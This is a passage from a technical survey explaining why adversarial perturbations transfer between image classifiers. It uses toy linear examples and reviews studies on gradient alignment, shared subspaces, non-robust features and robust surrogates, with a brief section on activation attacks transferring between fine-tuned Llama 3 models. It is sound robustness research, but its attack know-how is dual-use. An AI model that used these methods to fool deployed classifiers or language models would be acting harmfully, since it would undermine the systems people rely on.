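A victim's sensitivity to certain textures and frequencies explains much of the damage that attacks do across domains, but not why some surrogates work much better than others. Researchers have proposed several other explanations for transfer. Nearly all their evidence comes from networks trained on the same labels, so each explanation needs a further assumption to apply across domains. Small linear networks are a useful starting point because a few lines of arithmetic show exactly how a perturbation affects them.

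### Similar early features are not sufficient

Suppose a surrogate has the early filter (1, −1, 1, −1), which responds to alternating light and dark pixels, and the victim has a similar one, (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.04, or about 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbation that raises the surrogate's response most is (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04). It raises that response by 0.16, and because the filters are similar, it also raises the victim's by 0.12.

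Whether the victim makes an error depends on its later layers. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and the victim multiplies this feature by a weight and subtracts the result from the lead. A weight of 10 reduces the lead by 1.2 and changes the label, while a weight of 2 reduces it by only 0.24 and leaves the label the same. A weight of −10 increases the lead to 2.2.

Similar early features are therefore not sufficient for transfer. The attacker can't see the weights in the target's later layers, and a surrogate trained in another domain reveals little about them.

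### Matching early features are not necessary

The copying test can miss differences between units because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible mixing of the units. For the same reason, rotating the early features of a linear network need not change how it responds to an attack.

One network might read two pixels separately and output 3*x*₁ + *x*₂. Another could compute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2, which measures brightness, and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2, which detects an edge. If it weights these by 2√2 and √2, its output is also 3*x*₁ + *x*₂. No unit in one network matches a unit in the other, but every perturbation changes both outputs by the same amount.

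The rotated layer still holds the same information, and CKA would score the two layers as identical. But two linear networks can compute the same function with even less in common. Their output depends on only one weighted sum of the pixels, so two first layers with ten units each could have only that sum in common.

Rotating the surrogate's features also leaves many attacks on them unchanged. The rotation preserves the distance and angle between a layer's clean and perturbed activations, so the losses used by Nakka and Salzmann and by Zhang and colleagues would lead to the same perturbation. An attack on a single feature map, such as NAT, would generally produce a different perturbation.

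#### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Rectifiers limit the argument because a rotation applied before a rectifier can't always be undone after it. Suppose two units have activations of 1 and −1. A rectifier turns these into 1 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which the rectifier doesn't change, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The next layer then receives different numbers, so the network computes a different function. The next layer can undo a rotation applied after the rectifier. Before the rectifier, the only changes that can always be undone are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive constants, which leave the filters recognisable.

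The effect of a perturbation on a network's output depends only on the function the network computes from pixels to outputs. If two networks give the same output for every image within the perturbation budget, every allowed perturbation has the same effect on both, even if their features differ. Transfer without shared features is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that training produces it. Networks from different domains also compute different functions, since their labels differ.

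Adversarial perturbations can transfer to victims that have no early layers. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) computed perturbations on a surrogate, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. These fooled other networks with the same design 8% of the time on average, but random forests 74% of the time. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which compares individual pixel values with thresholds, so it has no filters in common with the surrogate.

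Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, inspected trees from random forests and found that the forests were likely easy to fool because they were themselves sensitive to small changes in the input. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Attacks on images and attacks on activations

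Attacks on images often transfer between classifiers, but two studies found that they hardly transfer between vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used the rotation argument to explain this difference. They distinguish between changing a network's input and adding a perturbation directly to its activations. Under this distinction, the attack of Zhang and colleagues is an input attack because it changes only pixels, even though its loss depends on activations.

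Let *φ*(*x*) be the activations at some layer of a network, which may be a nonlinear function of the image, and let *w*·*φ*(*x*) be the output. A second network has the same function but different activations, which a rotation matrix *Q* turns into the first network's. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally. A perturbation *δ* added to the activations changes the first network's output by *w*·*δ* and the second's by *w*·(*Qδ*). If the rotation is random, the second change is as likely to help the victim as to harm it. Relative to the first change, its average size is about

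$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where *H* is the number of activations. With 512 activations, that is 3.5%.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images from one class as another class. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on other networks as on the one used to find them. Perturbations of the activations at layers 1, 5, 7 and 9 mostly failed to transfer, though those at layer 1 sometimes succeeded. They suggest that the networks' activations have diverged less at that depth. This fits the idea that early layers are the most alike, but all ten networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same images and labels.

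Activation attacks did transfer between language models with a common parent. The team fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and attacked 13 versions of it. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA predicted transfer less well, because some independent pairs also scored as high as 0.99. This makes sense because CKA ignores rotations, which activation attacks depend on.

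Gupta and colleagues attribute the transfer of input attacks to networks learning similar functions from similar data. One could test this against the early-layer explanation by training a surrogate to copy a victim's outputs while keeping its first layer fixed as random filters. If the copy were accurate, attacks should still transfer well on Gupta and colleagues' account, whereas the early-layer explanation predicts a sharp drop.

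Two networks trained on different domains have no common function to learn, so this account is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

### Aligned gradients and simpler surrogates

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much a transferred attack should raise the victim's loss. They assume that the loss changes in a straight line over the small distance between the clean and perturbed image. An attacker who can move the image by a Euclidean distance of ε goes in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. The victim's loss then rises by

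$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert\cos\theta\;\le\;\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert$$

Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, and *θ* is its angle to the surrogate's gradient. The expression on the right is what an attacker who knew the victim's weights could achieve, and the cosine is the fraction of it that a transferred attack achieves.

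The four-pixel example fits this formula. The perturbation has length 0.08, and the cosine between the two filters is 0.95. The victim's gradient has length 15.8 when its weight is 10 and 3.2 when its weight is 2, so the formula gives changes of 1.2 and 0.24, as before. The two victims are equally aligned with the surrogate and differ only in sensitivity.

#### What early features contribute to alignment

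By the chain rule, a network's gradient is

$$\nabla_x\ell=J^{\top}g$$

where *J* records how each early feature responds to each pixel, and *g* records how the loss responds to each early feature. Shared early features would make *J* similar in two networks, but *g* depends on the later layers. Suppose two networks have exactly the same two early units, each reading one pixel. If one weights them by 3 and 1 and the other by 1 and −3, their gradients are at right angles. A small step along one network's gradient doesn't change the other's output at all.

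At least for small perturbations, gradient alignment is thus a condition that any explanation of transfer must meet, more than an alternative to the early-layer explanation. It still leads to a different prediction, that among surrogates whose early layers resemble the victim's equally well, those with better-aligned gradients should produce more damaging attacks. For attacks on internal features, the relevant angle is between the finished perturbation and the victim's gradient. An experimenter with access to both networks could measure this angle in any pair of domains.

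#### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested their account by attacking classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines and others that detected Android malware. The surrogates and victims for the digits learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each. These digit classifiers included linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and small fully connected networks. Surrogate and victim pairs with better-aligned gradients tended to have more similar perturbations, and a transferred attack then came closer to doing as much damage as a direct one.

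Attacks also transferred better, on average, from simpler surrogates. For each method, the team trained a simple version, with a strong penalty on large weights, and a more complex version with a weaker penalty or none. The simple versions' loss changed less when the training data changed, so attacks built on them were less likely to exploit an accident of one training set. Cutting the training data to 20% made surprisingly little difference for the simple versions.

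If this holds for image networks, attacks crafted on a simpler surrogate could be more effective than those crafted on a complex one with a larger set of general features, which the early-layer explanation gives no reason to expect. But these tests differ greatly from cross-domain attacks on convolutional networks. None of the digit or malware classifiers under attack was convolutional, and each surrogate's data came from the same source as its victim's.

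### Shared adversarial subspaces

Many different perturbations of an image can usually fool a given network. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many independent directions these perturbations span and how many of those directions also fool another network. The more directions two networks share, the easier it should be for an attacker to find one that transfers.

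They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the surrogate's loss enough to cause an error. If an error requires only a fraction *α* of the increase that a full step along the gradient would produce, the largest possible number of such perturbations is 1/*α*², rounded down, provided the image has at least that many values. For example, if a fifth of the full increase is enough, the maximum is 25. Each of these perturbations points partly along the gradient.

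| Networks reading handwritten digits | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions, but the convolutional ones shared only about a seventh. This only weakly supports the idea that large shared subspaces explain transfer between convolutional networks, though an attacker may need only two directions.

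The perturbations were also large, with a Euclidean length of 5. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by about 46 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the formula, doubling the length halves *α* and quadruples the number of directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the distance to the boundary increases smoothly from the most vulnerable direction to less vulnerable ones. The size of an adversarial subspace therefore seems to depend heavily on how large a perturbation is allowed.

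#### How close the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before each network changes its label. For one pair of digit classifiers, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary differed from it by 0.32 on average. When the victim had also been trained on attacked images, the difference was 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 typically goes well past both boundaries.

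An experimenter could test this by making two perturbations that disturb the surrogate's early layers equally, one ending just past the surrogate's decision boundary and the other far beyond it. If attacks transfer because the surrogate's and victim's boundaries are close together, the second perturbation should fool the victim much more often. If only the disturbance of early features matters, the two should fool it about equally often.

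It is harder to explain why the boundaries should be close across domains, because a boundary between two bird species has no counterpart in a network that diagnoses X-rays. One of the team's attacks, which needs no surrogate, illustrates the problem. It moves a handwritten three towards the average seven, or a seven towards the average three. This cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The attack works because any accurate classifier for these digits is likely to use the difference between the two averages, but a network trained on other images and labels has no such reason to use it.

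Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails between two vulnerable models. They changed two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. A quadratic model can distinguish the digits by the sign of the two pixels' product, but a linear model can't use the pixels because neither predicts the class alone. Before the change, attacks had transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still vulnerable, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other.

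Both models received the same images and labels, so even models that share a task don't necessarily share a weakness. The example is artificial, though, and the team leaves open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

### Predicting whether a single example will transfer

Fooling rates are averages over many images, but Katzir and Elovici asked whether an attacker could predict the outcome for one perturbed image and one victim. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. Two were surrogates and the other 100 were victims. For each of 100 images, they made 100 perturbations against each surrogate, using the same attack settings for both.

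Perturbations made with the same settings against the two surrogates had the same outcome 80% of the time in the untargeted test and 82% in the targeted one. Most of this agreement came from perturbations that fooled no victim. Without them, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. An attacker who knew everything about the victim except its random starting weights would still have had trouble predicting which perturbations would succeed.

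The two surrogates often gave different results, even though their early features should have been about as similar as separate training allows. This is a problem for any explanation based only on what the networks have in common. Shared features could still raise the average rate of transfer, but they don't determine which examples succeed.

Transfer is especially hard to predict for this attack because it stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so small differences between two networks' boundaries decide the outcome. Stronger perturbations that go well past the boundary should transfer more predictably, as the measurements by Tramèr and colleagues suggest.

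The choice of image affected transfer more than the choice of perturbation did. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.18 over all examples but 0.02 among perturbations of the same image. Some images are probably close to a decision boundary in most networks.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems. This is reasonable for an attacker who gets one attempt and must succeed, but it doesn't follow for one who can try many images and needs only some of them to work.

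### Non-robust features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to patterns in the training data. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

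It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation *δ* that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on clean images, but a small perturbation can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label.

Such a feature can be accurate and still invisible. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image has a faint fixed pattern that moves each of its 3,072 values up or down by 0.01, and the pattern is reversed in the other class. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 hides it from view. But a network can multiply each value by the sign of the pattern and take the average, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.0045. The result identifies the class correctly about 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing every value by 0.02, which makes the same calculation wrong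 about 99% of the time.

#### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that class and trained a new network on the resulting set. To a person, every image in the set looks mislabelled.

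The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong classes, so the useful information must have come from the perturbations. When the team chose the wrong classes at random for each image, accuracy was 63.3%.

If these patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool all those networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. As the account predicts, the architectures that learned most from these images were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from ResNet-50, although five architectures are a small sample.

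#### Adversarial examples without useful features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned how much of the new network's accuracy comes from non-robust features, since the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust ones. In the version with random target classes, these traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the network's 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker when each class is always given the same wrong label, because the network then learns to associate the strong robust features in the images with the wrong class.

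Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no transferable features at all. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the correct one:

$$\min_{x'}\ L(f,x',y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

Here *f* is the network under attack and the *f*ᵢ are the others, all trained on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8, these perturbations fooled the attacked network on 98.6% of images but a newly trained one on 0.8%. Ordinary perturbations fooled the new network on 52.1%. Nakkiran also trained a network on the non-transferring examples, and it classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

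This contradicts the view that all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns in the data. It also strengthens the link between those patterns and transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in their reply, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common the two types are. It measured how much each perturbation changed the outputs of four other networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. The lowest group contained perturbations that changed these outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference between two images of the relevant classes. On CIFAR-10, this group made up 64.3% of successful attacks with a budget of 1, 14.5% with a budget of 5 and 0.2% with a budget of 8.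 At the budgets of 10 and 16 used in most cross-domain experiments, nearly all successful attacks would probably affect other networks trained on the same data.

The measure is partly circular as an explanation of transfer, because it uses transfer to decide which perturbations involve features of the data. Crawford and colleagues give some independent support. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, as they had the training images. A pattern that a network learned from such varied images should survive these changes. Ordinary attacks still produced the target label 95.1% of the time, but attacks built not to transfer did so only 3.9% of the time.

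#### What the account needs when the datasets differ

Ilyas and colleagues assume that the surrogate and victim learn from separate samples of the same kind of data. In their definition, a pattern's usefulness depends on the labels *y*, so a pattern useful in one domain may be useless in another. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that even networks of the same design can learn different representations when their sets of classes only partly overlap.

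Fragile patterns could explain cross-domain transfer only if the same patterns helped predict the labels in both domains. This is plausible for birds and ImageNet, since fine textures could help with both, but less so for X-rays and photographs, unless the X-ray network had kept patterns from its ImageNet pretraining. For an untargeted attack, the pattern wouldn't have to mean the same thing in both domains, but the victim network would still have to rely on it.

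An experimenter could train two surrogates on the same photographs, one to name the animal and the other to name the background, and test their attacks on a victim that names animals. Both surrogates should learn general edge and colour filters, so the early-layer explanation predicts similar transfer. If non-robust features are the cause, attacks from the animal-naming surrogate should transfer better, because it is more likely to learn the same patterns as the victim.

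Evidence from surrogates trained without labels fits poorly with a strict version of the account. Malik and colleagues trained networks to restore paintings and comics, with no classes to predict, yet perturbations made using those networks harmed photograph classifiers. Some patterns that help restore an image may also help classify it, but Ilyas and colleagues' definition doesn't guarantee that.

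### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, changed how the surrogate was trained but kept its architecture and underlying training images the same. They used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs with small adversarial perturbations added. The *robustness parameter* is the maximum Euclidean length of those perturbations, and a value of zero means ordinary training.

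The table shows how often attacks with a budget of 16 produced a randomly chosen target label. Each column uses the same 1,000 images and the same loss.

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Robustness 0.1 | Robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
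| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred better to every victim when the surrogate was slightly robust. Making the surrogate more robust than that reduced success on the convolutional networks but not on the two transformers. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not respond to many of the fragile patterns that ordinary victims use, so attacks built on it do not change those patterns. A slightly robust surrogate still responds to many of them.

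The early-layer explanation doesn't obviously account for these differences. All the surrogates had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, so all should have had general early features. Robust training may produce more general filters near the input, but the experiment doesn't test that. The results also fit the account of Demontis and colleagues, since robust training tends to make a network's loss smoother.

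#### Labels can transfer when features don't

Springer and colleagues also tested whether an attack changes the victim's internal features in the same way as the surrogate's. They perturbed one image until its activations in the surrogate's next-to-last layer resembled those of a different image. They then gave both images to the victim and measured the cosine similarity between its activations for the two at the corresponding layer.

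With an ordinary surrogate, the similarity was 0.33 in VGG-16, 0.09 in EfficientNet-B4 and 0.07 in a vision transformer. With a robustness parameter of 0.1, it rose to 0.53, 0.24 and 0.20. Despite the low similarity, the ordinary surrogate could make EfficientNet-B4 produce a chosen label 39.6% of the time. Springer and colleagues infer that attacks from ordinary networks rely on a slight overlap of features, or on a few very vulnerable features.

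However, the two tests used different attacks, and the similarity table has no baseline for unperturbed images. The table also covers only a layer near the output, so early features could still match well while later layers process the same disturbance differently.

If this account holds across domains, a slightly robust surrogate should produce attacks that transfer better than those from an ordinary surrogate trained on the same images. Malik and colleagues' results suggest this, since training on slightly perturbed images made their surrogates more effective. But those surrogates weren't classifiers, so a direct test would repeat the comparison with two X-ray classifiers trained from random weights, only one of which is made slightly robust.
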